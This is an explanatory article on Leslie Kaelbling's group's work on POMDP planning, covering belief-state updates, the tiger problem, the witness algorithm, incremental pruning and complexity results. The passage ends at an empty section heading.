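# Leslie Kaelbling's work on planning under partial observability and the 1998 paper "Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains"

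## What is a POMDP, and why did AI planners want one?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must act without knowing for certain what state the world is in. The agent's actions have uncertain effects, its observations are unreliable, and it earns rewards as it goes. Solving the model means finding the behaviour with the highest expected reward. The model comes from operations research, the mathematical study of decisions in industry and logistics. In the 1990s, a group at Brown University that included the computer scientist Leslie Kaelbling brought it to AI planning, the part of artificial intelligence concerned with working out in advance what an agent should do.

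Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) open *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* with a robot in a large office building. The robot has a map, but its movements and sensors are unreliable. Sometimes it stays where it is when it should drive to the next intersection, or goes too far, and sometimes its sensors register a corridor as a corner. To estimate its position, it has to combine the map with a record of its past actions and observations. Engineers often do this with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate as a single bell-shaped distribution around a best guess. A single bell curve can't represent this robot's uncertainty, because the robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, with some chance of the fifth. It still has to choose whether to act on the most likely location or take time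 to read a sign on the wall.

### The parts of the model

Suppose the robot always knows where it is. Its problem is then a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. S is a finite set of states of the world, here the places where the robot might be, and A is a finite set of actions. The transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that the world ends up in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a) gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so how the robot reached an intersection doesn't affect where its next move will take it.

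The horizon is the number of steps over which reward counts. With a finite horizon of k steps, the agent maximizes the expected sum of its next k rewards. Since people rarely know the right k, they often let the horizon run to infinity and shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent then maximizes the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its face value, and the infinite sum stays finite. The same formula fits an agent whose run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

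A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Under a finite horizon, the best policy changes as time runs out, since an agent on its last step has no later rewards to consider. Under the infinite discounted horizon, the expected time remaining never changes, so some fixed policy is optimal at every step.

A POMDP adds a finite set of observations, Ω, and an observation function, O, to the four parts of an MDP. O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent observes o after taking action a and landing in state s′. The agent receives these observations instead of the state itself.

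The simplest policy ties each action to the latest observation and keeps no memory, so the office robot makes the same move at every junction that looks the same. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994), Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman noted that even the best policy of roughly this kind can perform arbitrarily badly. Choosing randomly among several actions helps a little, because it breaks the loops in which a fixed rule gets stuck, but the agent needs some memory to do really well.

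### Keeping track of a hidden state

What it remembers is its belief state, b. Despite the name this is only a list of probabilities, one for each state of the world, adding up to 1. After the agent takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of any state s′:

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) × Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b)

The model supplies everything on the right. The observation depends only on the action and on where the agent landed, so the first factor is O(s′, a, o). The second factor adds up all the ways of arriving in s′, each weighted by how likely the agent was to start there. So

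b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator is the same for every s′ and merely makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with the goal at square 3. The agent recognizes the goal when it stands on it, but the other three squares look identical. Its two actions are EAST and WEST. Each succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the agent the opposite way, and an agent that runs into an end wall stays put. The agent is equally likely to start on any square except the goal, so its initial belief is b = [1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3]. It then takes the action EAST and does not see the goal.

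| Square | Ways of arriving there | Probability before looking | After not seeing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slip west from 1 (wall) or from 2: 1/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.067 / 0.667 = 0.10 |
| 2 | Move east from 1: 1/3 × 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.300 / 0.667 = 0.45 |
| 3 (goal) | Move east from 2 or slip west from 4: 1/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.1 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 4 | Push east from 4 (wall): 1/3 × 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.300 / 0.667 = 0.45 |

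Square 3 is ruled out because the agent would have seen the goal there. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.667, and dividing by that number gives the new belief state, [0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45]. If the agent goes EAST again and still sees no goal, the same calculation gives [0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736], so the agent has most likely been pushing against the east wall all along.

In the 1994 paper's corridor, moves never failed, so after two steps east without finding the goal, the agent knew its position. If moves can fail, an agent that hasn't seen the goal still has some probability of being in each of the other squares.

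Once the agent has its belief state, it can discard the history. Updating the belief state requires only the old belief state, the action and the observation, so two agents with different pasts but the same belief state face the same prospects. Knowing more about the past would not help either of them earn a higher reward. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic.

The single most probable state is a shorter summary, but it does not have the property. After the first EAST action, squares 2 and 4 tie at a probability of 0.45, and the goal lies east of one and west of the other. Even without a tie, the most probable state leaves out how much doubt remains. With the same most likely position, a robot should usually drive on if that position's probability is 0.99, but may do better to look for a landmark if it is 0.4.

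Because the belief state holds all the useful information, the POMDP turns into an ordinary MDP with belief states in place of world states. This is the belief MDP. It is fully observable, since the agent always knows its own belief state. The actions stay the same, and each action leads to at most one new belief state per possible observation. The reward for action a in belief state b is the average of the original rewards, weighted by belief:

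ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

Cassandra and colleagues argue that the agent cannot "purposely delude itself" into earning more reward, even though its reward is calculated from its beliefs, because the update determines what it believes. In the corridor, before the agent looks, it believes it is at the goal with probability 1/3. Looking will raise that belief to 1 with probability 1/3 and lower it to 0 with probability 2/3, so the average stays at 1/3. The argument requires a correct model. If the designer understates a goal detector's rate of false alarms, the agent will expect rewards it does not receive.

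### Origins in operations research

These ideas predate the Brown group's work. The first of the two contributions Kaelbling and colleagues list is to summarize work from operations research and connect it to AI. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits the first explicit POMDP to Alvin Drake. The probable source is his MIT doctoral thesis, Drake (1962), *Observation of a Markov process through a noisy channel*, supervised by Ronald Howard, a pioneer of MDPs. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, came to the problem from control theory, and the Brown group cites this paper for the step from the POMDP to the belief MDP.

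According to Lovejoy's *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, Edward Sondik derived the first exact algorithm in his 1971 Stanford dissertation. Two years later, Smallwood and Sondik published *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*. Its worked example is machine maintenance, where the controller cannot inspect the machine's internal state and has to judge it from outputs that are only loosely related to it. Monahan surveys other uses, including quality control and internal auditing. But in 1991 Lovejoy called the model's applied potential "largely unrealized" and blamed the lack of workable solution methods.

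Brown University's *Tony's POMDP Page* (1999), which Cassandra maintained, dates most of the group's work from the spring of 1994 to the fall of 1997. The group was not quite alone in AI, since its 1998 article cites earlier papers by Chrisman and McCallum on agents that learn to act when different situations look alike. But the field's attention shifted in those years, and in 1998 Cassandra wrote in *A Survey of POMDP Applications* that most recent research interest in the model came from AI. Cassandra was not a neutral observer, but the survey describes this concentration in AI as a drawback because it had kept the applications narrow.

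### What the planners of the day could not do

A classical planner, such as SNLP or UCPOP, takes a known starting state, a goal and a set of actions whose effects are certain. It returns a list of actions, sometimes with the order only partly specified. It can calculate the state after every step in advance, so it doesn't need sensors. In the office building, such a plan fails the first time the robot overshoots an intersection.

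By the early 1990s several groups were relaxing these assumptions. CNLP, a planner that Mark Peot and David Smith published in 1992, allows a fact to be true, false or "unknown", and it can build plans that branch on what the agent finds out. Kaelbling and colleagues object that CNLP cannot represent degrees of uncertainty. An agent that is fairly sure of the combination to a lock might sensibly try it before looking it up, but CNLP can only treat the combination as "unknown". It also lists the possible outcomes of an action without their likelihoods, so it has to prepare for every one of them. Draper, Hanks and Weld, who developed a rival planner, had already pointed out in *Probabilistic Planning with Information Gathering and Contingent Execution* that CNLP cannot model a sensor that is sometimes wrong.

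Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld brought probabilities into planning with BURIDAN, which they built at the University of Washington and described in *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (1994). The user supplies a probability distribution over starting states and a threshold, and BURIDAN searches for a plan whose chance of success is at least that high. In their example, a robot has to pick up a block with a gripper that is dry with probability 0.7. A dry gripper succeeds 95% of the time and a wet one 50%, so grabbing the block right away works with probability 0.815. To pass a threshold of 0.9, BURIDAN adds a drying step that works 80% of the time, which raises the probability of success to 0.923. The robot goes through the drying step even when the gripper is already dry, because a BURIDAN plan doesn't use observations.

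C-BURIDAN, a planner by Draper and colleagues, includes observations in its plans. In their example, a robot must ship good widgets and reject flawed ones, and 30% of widgets are flawed. The robot cannot see flaws, but at the start every flawed widget also has a blemish, which an inspection detects nine times out of ten. Inspection raises the best plan's probability of handling the widget correctly from 0.7 to 0.97. The planner also finds the required order, which is to inspect before painting, because paint covers the blemish but leaves the flaw.

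C-BURIDAN therefore already had noisy sensors, probabilities and branching plans, and Kaelbling and colleagues name it and BURIDAN as the work closest to their own. The remaining difference was in what counts as a good plan. C-BURIDAN stops at the first plan that clears the threshold. Its authors call its solutions "satisficing rather than optimal" and leave explicit measures of a plan's worth to future work, so C-BURIDAN cannot determine whether a second inspection would be worth the time.

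Kaelbling and colleagues concede that one can convert many reward problems into goal problems of similar size, and vice versa, so rewards do not by themselves make a planner more powerful. The gain comes from looking for the best plan instead of an adequate one. Their model also suits an agent that keeps working indefinitely, with no final goal.

### One calculation for acting and learning

The main argument for the POMDP is that it needs no separate category of sensing actions. In the office building, stopping to ask for directions costs the robot time, and driving into a wall at least reveals a dead end. Nearly everything an agent does changes both the world and what it knows. The value function V, which gives the expected total reward from each belief state if the agent acts optimally from then on, covers both effects in one equation:

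V(b) = maxₐ [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

Here b′ is the belief state that follows from action a and observation o. An action that only gathers information may bring no immediate reward, or even a negative one. Its benefit, if any, comes from leading to belief states with a higher V. The group's best-known illustration is the tiger problem, in which an agent can accept a negative reward to listen before it opens one of two doors.

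The corridor shows this weighing on a small scale. After its first EAST, the agent holds the belief [0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45]. EAST and WEST now have the same 45% chance of reaching the goal on the next move, but they leave the agent in different situations if they miss. If WEST misses, the agent is 90% sure it is on square 1, two squares from the goal, and no single move then has more than an 8% chance of reaching the goal. If EAST misses, the agent is less sure of its position, with 74% on square 4, but moving WEST then has a 68% chance of success. Over two moves, starting with EAST reaches the goal 82% of the time, and starting with WEST reaches it at most 49% of the time. Here the better position matters more than the extra certainty, and the agent can choose correctly without assigning information a separate value.

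Operations researchers knew this well. Lovejoy had recommended POMDPs in 1991 for settings where one action both steers a system and yields information about it. The model was more unusual for AI planners, who were adding sensing to their systems piece by piece.

Planning with a POMDP requires a complete and correct model. Before planning starts, someone must supply the probability of every outcome of every action in every state, and of every observation. Learning these numbers from data is a separate problem, which the 1998 article leaves aside. The method also requires a list of every state. C-BURIDAN describes its widget with five yes-or-no facts, and the description of each action includes only the facts that matter to it. A POMDP in the form that Kaelbling and colleagues use would need all 32 combinations. With twenty such facts, there are more than a million states, and the full transition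 table for a single action has about a trillion entries. Kaelbling and colleagues call the listing of states a weakness of their methods, though they add that planners working from compact descriptions of a POMDP had not yet proved significantly faster.

Finding an optimal policy is the hardest part, even when the model is small and correct. The policy has to give an action for every belief state, and the corridor has infinitely many of them despite having only four squares.

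## How does the witness algorithm find an optimal plan?

A finite set of plans is enough to cover the infinitely many belief states, because an agent with a fixed number of steps left, and finitely many actions and observations, can behave in only finitely many ways. Exact methods look for the plans that are best for some belief states and discard the rest. The tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use as their main example, is small enough to follow by hand.

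An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door or listen. It receives 10 for opening the correct door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Its belief state is one number, p, the probability that the tiger is on the left. Once the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger behind a random door, so p returns to 0.5.

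With one step left, only immediate rewards count. Opening the right door is worth

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

and listening is worth −1, so opening the right door pays only if p is above 0.9. By the same reasoning, opening the left door pays only if p is below 0.1. In between, the agent should listen, even though it will have no chance to use what it hears, because listening is the cheapest way of not opening a door. At even odds, opening either door is worth −45.

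### Policy trees and value vectors

With two steps left, a plan consists of a first action and, for each possible observation, a second action. For example, the agent could listen, then open the right door if it hears the tiger on the left, or listen again if it hears the tiger on the right. Such a plan is called a policy tree, and longer policy trees have a subtree in place of each second action.

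The value of a tree depends on where the tiger really is, so the calculation treats each true state separately. In general, a tree that starts with action a is worth

V(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) Σₒ O(s′, a, o) Vₒ(s′)

in state s, where Vₒ is the value of the subtree that follows observation o. The two-step example has no discounting, so γ is 1. If the tiger is on the left, the agent pays 1 to listen. It then hears correctly with probability 0.85 and earns 10, or hears wrongly and pays 1 to listen again:

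−1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−1) = 7.35

If the tiger is on the right, the agent opens the wrong door whenever it mishears:

−1 + 0.15 × (−100) + 0.85 × (−1) = −16.85

The tree's value vector is therefore (7.35, −16.85), with the tiger on the left first and on the right second.

The agent does not know which entry applies, so it weights them by its belief. That gives 7.35p − 16.85(1 − p), or 24.2p − 16.85, which is a straight line when plotted against p. Every policy tree has such a line. With three states the line becomes a plane, and with more states it becomes the higher-dimensional equivalent. The highest line at each belief state gives the best value the agent can achieve there, so the value function is the upper edge of a finite collection of lines. This edge is piecewise linear, meaning it consists of straight segments, and convex, meaning it can bend only upward. Sondik established this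 shape in 1971.

Convexity also means that an agent at even odds can never expect more reward than the average of what it would expect if it knew the tiger was behind one door or the other. With one step left, it expects −1 at even odds and 10 if it knows where the tiger is, so it should give up at most 11 to learn the tiger's location before that step.

### Building every tree

The simplest exact method, exhaustive enumeration, builds the t-step trees out of the (t − 1)-step trees. It needs only those shorter trees that are best somewhere, since one of them is always at least as good as any alternative. If V is the set of useful shorter trees, there are |A| ways to choose the first action and |V| ways to choose the subtree for each observation, which makes

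|A| × |V|^|Ω|

candidates. For the tiger problem with two steps left, this is 3 × 3² = 27. The method then computes the 27 value vectors and prunes those that are not the highest anywhere. Five remain:

| What the agent does after listening | Value vector | Best when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the left door, whatever it hears | (−101, 9) | 0 and 0.02 |
| Opens the left door if it hears the tiger on the right, otherwise listens | (−16.85, 7.35) | 0.02 and 0.39 |
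| Listens again | (−2, −2) | 0.39 and 0.61 |
| Opens the right door if it hears the tiger on the left, otherwise listens | (7.35, −16.85) | 0.61 and 0.98 |
| Opens the right door, whatever it hears | (9, −101) | 0.98 and 1 |

The boundaries are the points where neighbouring lines cross. For example, 24.2p − 16.85 equals −2 at p = 0.61. The table leaves out the plan of listening once and then opening the door away from the sound. That plan is worth −7.5 wherever the tiger is, so listening twice is always better.

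Kaelbling and colleagues remark that an agent with two steps left always listens first, but at the two extremes of belief, opening a door first is equally good. An agent that opens the right-hand door and then listens earns 10 − 1 if the tiger is on the left and −100 − 1 if it is on the right. This gives the vector (9, −101), the same as in the last row of the table. The paper treats trees with equal values as identical, so its figure omits the alternative. With any discount factor below 1, an agent that is nearly certain should open the door first, because the reward then comes a step sooner.

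With three steps left, opening a door and listening are again tied for an agent that is certain. With four steps left, opening first becomes strictly better for an agent that is sure enough, because the three steps that remain are enough for a worthwhile new round. Starting that round from even odds, the agent can listen twice and open a door if the two sounds agree, which is worth 2.72 on average.

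Pruning keeps enumeration manageable here. The five useful trees give 3 × 5² = 75 candidates for three steps, whereas keeping all 27 would give 2,187. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of observations. With ten useful trees and 15 observations, enumeration builds 10¹⁵ candidates for each action, even if only a handful are useful.

### Searching for what is missing

The witness algorithm avoids building all the candidate trees. It takes one action a at a time and collects the set Qₐ, which contains the useful trees among those that start with a. It then pools the sets for all the actions and prunes once more. Sondik's dissertation had already described a method with a similar form, but apparently nobody implemented it for more than 25 years.

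For any single belief state, the algorithm can easily construct the best tree that starts with action a. It updates the belief for each possible observation and picks the shorter tree that is best for the updated belief. The hard part is knowing which belief states to try and when to stop. Suppose the algorithm has a list of some useful trees for action a. If the best tree on the list does worse at some belief state than the best possible tree starting with a, that belief state is a witness point, since it proves that the list is incomplete.

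According to the witness theorem, a list of trees is incomplete if and only if changing the subtree for one observation in some tree on the list produces a tree with a higher value than every tree on the list at some belief state. The search for such belief states therefore takes only a finite number of checks.

If the changed tree beats the whole list at some belief state, then the list lacks the best tree for that state. Conversely, suppose a useful tree is missing from the list. At some belief state, it beats every listed tree, including the best one there. The missing tree and this best listed tree start with the same action, so they earn the same immediate reward and lead to each observation with the same probability. The missing tree's advantage is therefore a sum with one term for each observation, and at least one term must be positive. Replacing the listed tree's subtree for that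 observation with the missing tree's subtree gives a new tree that beats the best listed tree at this belief state, and therefore beats the whole list there.

In the tiger problem, suppose that the list contains only "listen, then listen" and that the agent is certain the tiger is on the left. The best tree listens and then opens the right door whatever the agent hears. It is worth 9, which is 11 more than the listed tree's −2. Of this advantage, 0.85 × 11 = 9.35 comes from the case in which the agent hears the tiger on the left, and 0.15 × 11 = 1.65 from the other case. Changing either subtree alone is therefore an improvement.

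The theorem limits which trees the algorithm has to check, but each of them could be better at any of infinitely many belief states. A linear program handles this part. Linear programming is a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. Here the unknowns are the belief state b and a number δ, the advantage of the new tree over the best tree on the list:

maximize δ, subject to

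- V_new(b) − V_u(b) ≥ δ for every tree u on the list
- b(s) ≥ 0 for every state s, and Σₛ b(s) = 1

If the largest possible δ is positive, then b is a witness point. Otherwise, the new tree is no improvement anywhere.

### One round by hand

The algorithm keeps an agenda of trees it still has to check. For LISTEN, it can start with the tree that is best at even odds, "listen, then listen", worth (−2, −2). It adds this tree to the list and puts four variants on the agenda, each made by changing one of the tree's two subtrees.

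Take the variant that opens the right door after hearing the tiger on the left, worth (7.35, −16.85). The list contains one tree, so the linear program has one improvement constraint:

9.35p − 14.85(1 − p) ≥ δ

The largest δ is 9.35, at p = 1, so the belief that the tiger is certainly on the left is a witness point. The algorithm constructs the best tree for that point. An agent certain of the tiger's location stays certain whatever it hears, so it should open the right-hand door after either observation. The algorithm adds this tree, worth (9, −101), to the list and puts its one-subtree variants on the agenda.

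The algorithm uses the variant only to find the witness point, then constructs the tree it adds to the list from scratch. *Littman, et al Witness Algorithm*, a page of the online tutorial *POMDPs for Dummies*, explains that the check changes the plan for only one observation, but at the witness point a different choice may be better for several observations at once.

The variant stays on the agenda, and the algorithm checks it again against the longer list. There are now two improvement constraints:

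9.35p − 14.85(1 − p) ≥ δ

−1.65p + 84.15(1 − p) ≥ δ

A high p is better for the first and a low p for the second. The best compromise is p = 0.9, where δ is 6.93, so this is another witness point. From p = 0.9, hearing the tiger on the left raises the belief to 0.98, which is high enough for the agent to open the right-hand door. Hearing it on the right lowers the belief to 0.61, and the agent should listen again. This time the best tree is the variant, so the algorithm adds it to the list. A third check finds no advantage, so the algorithm removes the variant from the agenda.

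The algorithm finds the mirror images of these two trees at witness points where the tiger is probably on the right. The list then contains the five trees in the table, and every remaining variant fails its check. For example, the plan of opening the door away from the first sound is always worth at least 5.5 less than the best tree on the list. By the theorem, the list is complete when the agenda is empty.

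The algorithm finishes sooner for the two door-opening actions. After opening a door, the agent's belief is 50/50 whatever it hears, so its best next step is to listen. Each door therefore has one useful tree, worth (9, −101) for the right door and (−101, 9) for the left. The sets for the three actions contain seven trees, and pruning the ties leaves five.

The witness algorithm saves no work on a problem this small. For LISTEN, it solves up to 26 linear programs under the bounds given by Kaelbling and colleagues, while enumeration builds only nine trees that start with LISTEN. The algorithm saves work when there are more observations. With ten shorter trees and 15 observations, as before, and 100 useful trees for the action, it solves at most 13,601 linear programs, while enumeration builds 10¹⁵ trees.

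### From trees to a plan graph

This process extends the plans by one step. To plan further ahead, the algorithm repeats it, using each set of trees as the subtrees of the next. This repetition is called value iteration. With an infinite horizon and a discount factor γ, it stops when the value function changes by less than a small ε at every belief state. The resulting policy's value is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best possible value. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.018.

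In the discounted tiger problem, the pattern of the trees stopped changing at 56 steps. By 105 steps, successive sets of value vectors were identical to within the computer's precision. Each region of belief states then had one best action, and each observation led from that region to a single region in the next set. Since the sets now had the same structure, Kaelbling and colleagues could redraw the arrows between them to lead back into the same set. This produced a plan graph in which each node gives an action and each observation determines the next node. The agent only has to remember its current node and doesn't need to calculate probabilities.

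For an agent that starts at even odds, the tiger problem's plan graph has five nodes and amounts to a simple rule. The agent listens until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, and then it opens the other door. Only the difference counts, because one sound from each side cancel out in the belief update. A lead of one gives a belief of 0.85, which would not be enough even on the last step. A lead of two gives

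0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97

The agent reaches this lead after an average of 2.7 listens. Cassandra and colleagues published the same graph in 1994. They also found that as the penalty for meeting the tiger shrinks, the best plan drops to a single listen and eventually to none.

If hearing is only 65% reliable, the agent needs a lead of five, which takes about 15 listens on average and gives a belief of 0.96. A lead of four gives 0.92, which is enough on the last step, but an agent with many steps left does better to keep listening. The plan graph grows from five nodes to eleven, although the problem still has two states, three actions and two observations. Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no way to tell from a problem's size how large its optimal plan graph could become. Some problems, including simple ones with two states, have no finite optimal plan graph because the agent would have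 to count without limit.

### What the running-time guarantee covers

The witness algorithm is guaranteed to complete one pass of value iteration, the step from (t − 1)-step trees to t-step trees, in polynomial time. This means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the numbers of states, actions and observations, the number of useful trees from the previous pass, and the total number of trees in the per-action sets Qₐ. The guarantee does not limit how much these sets grow from one pass to the next.

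It also does not depend on the size of the final, pruned set. In the tiger problem, the per-action sets are only slightly larger than the final set, with seven trees compared with five, but in the worst case they can be exponentially larger. The algorithm may then spend most of its time working out how best to continue after an action that the agent should never take. Kaelbling and colleagues report that this seems to be rare in practice. They also acknowledge that Hsien-Te Cheng's older linear support algorithm can solve some of these problems in polynomial time when theirs needs exponential time. The witness algorithm has the advantage on other problems, where the per-action sets are small but the earlier algorithms still take exponential time.

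A guarantee in terms of the final set would be much harder to get, because an algorithm that achieved it would imply that NP = RP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. RP is the class that a randomized algorithm can decide in polynomial time, with a limited chance of wrongly answering "no" and no chance of wrongly answering "yes". If the two were equal, every problem in NP would have a fast randomized algorithm. Nobody has ruled this out, since doing so would also settle the P versus NP problem, which Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), calls the biggest open problem in mathematics.

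The group's early claims were stronger. In 1994, Cassandra and colleagues wrote that, of the algorithms they discussed, only theirs seemed certain to avoid exponential running time whenever the final value function did not need exponentially many vectors. An exact algorithm with that guarantee would imply NP = RP. But their version was not quite exact. Its linear program needed a tolerance, so the algorithm could stop while the value function was still slightly wrong, and very small tolerances made the calculation unstable.

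*The Witness Algorithm* (Littman, 1994) argued that the method was superior "in an important complexity-theoretic sense". *Efficient dynamic-programming updates in partially observable Markov decision processes* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) showed that exact updates are intractable in general and claimed efficiency only for a restricted class of problems. The 1998 article makes the same narrower claim, and its linear program has no tolerance.

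The guarantee also requires the number of digits in the model's probabilities and rewards to be polynomial in the other quantities. This condition comes from linear programming, where the classical polynomial bound allows more arithmetic operations when the numbers are longer, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*. This algorithm removes the condition if one counts only arithmetic operations, but the running time still depends on the size of the per-action sets, and the NP = RP obstacle remains.

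## How far can exact solution go, and what replaced it?

The witness algorithm solves the tiger problem easily, but Kaelbling and colleagues concluded from experiments that it becomes impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. An office building has far more than 15 places. When their article appeared in 1998, a faster exact method already existed, which two of the three authors had helped refine.

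### Incremental pruning

Zhang and Liu introduced this method, incremental pruning, in 1996. Cassandra, Littman and Zhang analysed it and added a faster variant in *Incremental Pruning* (1997). For a given first action, the value of a policy tree is a sum with one term for each observation. Enumeration chooses the subtrees for all the observations before pruning, while incremental pruning prunes as it adds each observation. It adds the possible terms for the first two observations in every combination and prunes the sums. It then combines the remaining sums with the terms for the third observation, prunes again, and repeats this for the other observations.

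Early pruning is safe because if some other partial sum is at least as good at every belief state, it stays at least as good when the same terms are added to both. The lists of partial sums also never grow longer than the final list of trees, because wherever a finished tree is best, the partial sum inside it was best too.

In the earlier example, with ten shorter trees, 15 observations and 100 useful trees for the action, the first merge produces 100 sums and each of the 13 later merges produces at most 1,000, for a total of at most 13,100, compared with 10¹⁵ for enumeration. Incremental pruning needs about as many linear programs here as the witness algorithm, but its programs are often smaller because its early lists are short. The faster variant, called restricted region, shrinks them further by comparing each sum only with sums that share one of its two parts. The size of these programs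 matters because solving them took more than 95% of the running time in the 1997 paper's profile.

The paper compares the methods' running times on nine test problems, using a SPARC-10 workstation and an eight-hour limit. The authors ran each problem for as many steps as the witness algorithm could complete in two hours, or until the values converged.

| Problem | States | Observations | Steps | Final vectors | Witness | Restricted region | Enumeration |
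|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | 4 | 2 | 70 | 4 | 9.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Part painting | 4 | 2 | 371 | 9 | 5,608 | 5,226 | 1,117 |
| 4x4 maze | 16 | 2 | 374 | 20 | 3,226 | 909 | 217 |
| Cheese maze | 11 | 7 | 373 | 14 | 352 | 203 | over 28,800 |
| 4x3 maze | 11 | 6 | 8 | 436 | 727 | 157 | over 28,800 |
| 4x3 maze, fully observable | 11 | 11 | 367 | 4 | 25 | 23 | over 28,800 |
| Network | 7 | 2 | 14 | 438 | 6,423 | 723 | over 28,800 |
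| Shuttle | 8 | 5 | 7 | 481 | 1,677 | 146 | over 28,800 |
| Aircraft ID | 12 | 5 | 4 | 258 | 417 | 166 | over 28,800 |

Enumeration was the fastest method on the three problems it finished, all of which have two observations and few vectors. On the 4x3 maze, enumeration would require about 7 × 10¹⁵ candidates for each action at the ninth step. Cheng's linear support algorithm ran out of memory on all nine problems.

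The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a problem is to solve. The 4x3 maze needs 436 vectors after eight steps, but only four after 367 steps if the agent can always see where it is.

The faster restricted-region variant mostly made it possible to plan more steps ahead. Over 20 steps of the Network problem, the witness algorithm ran out of time, while the variant took 2,621 seconds. On Shuttle, going from seven steps to nine raised the variant's time from 146 seconds to 2,768, 19 times as long.

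### What no algorithm can do

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time method for POMDPs would therefore also make it possible to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from alternation. The agent must choose an action that leaves it a suitable next action for each observation that may follow, and the same requirement applies at every later step. The witness algorithm's polynomial guarantee does not contradict this result because it covers only one pass.

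In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved a stronger result for infinite horizons: no algorithm can decide, for every such POMDP, whether some policy is worth more than a given threshold. This holds even with discounting.

A discounted problem can still be solved to any chosen accuracy. If no reward is larger than R in size, everything the agent earns after the first n steps changes the total by at most γⁿR/(1 − γ), so value iteration can stop once this bound is small enough. In the tiger problem, where R is 100, the bound falls below 0.01 after 110 steps with γ = 0.9 and after 1,375 steps with γ = 0.99. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (2026) notes that the remaining difficulty is scale. This difficulty is serious in the Shuttle problem, where nine exact steps took 46 minutes.

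The two results are consistent because an approximation can leave the threshold question open. Suppose the best policy is worth exactly 20, and the question is whether any policy is worth more than 20. Longer calculations narrow the range of possible values, but 20 always stays inside it, so they never settle the question.

Without discounting, distant rewards count in full, so no stopping point guarantees a small error. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) finds the same divide in models whose probabilities are known only to lie within a given set: questions about total or long-run average reward are undecidable, while discounted values can be approximated as closely as one likes. Some restricted classes of POMDPs are decidable but still slow to solve. For "revealing" POMDPs, in which the agent now and then learns the exact state, *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing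 POMDPs* (2026) proves that approximating the long-run average reward is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case.

Accepting an approximate solution does not generally make planning fast. Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk showed in 2001 that, for several kinds of POMDP, probably no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor or a constant amount of the optimum, and that for some kinds none can.

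All of these are worst-case results, and Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi found a natural condition that excludes the worst cases. They assume that clearly different belief states always lead to clearly different probabilities of what the agent will observe. The agent's earlier beliefs then soon stop mattering, so it can act almost optimally using a short window of recent actions and observations. This gives a planning algorithm that runs in quasipolynomial time, meaning its running time grows roughly like n raised to a power of log n. For n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, which is far less than 2ⁿ, at about 10³⁰¹, but still too many operations to carry out. They also proved that, under a standard assumption about hard problems, no algorithm can do much better. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) gives a planner for another restricted class, which stores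 the time, a short stretch of recent history and a rounded list of weights.

Some infinite-horizon problems, including the tiger problem, have a finite exact solution. Sondik had described a method that solves all such problems in finite time by improving a whole policy at once. Kaelbling and colleagues conjectured in 1998 that value iteration could be made to do the same. But they suggested the tiger problem as a possible counterexample to their own algorithm's convergence, because the calculation took longer to settle when the arithmetic was more precise, so it may have finished only because of rounding.

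### Cheaper policies

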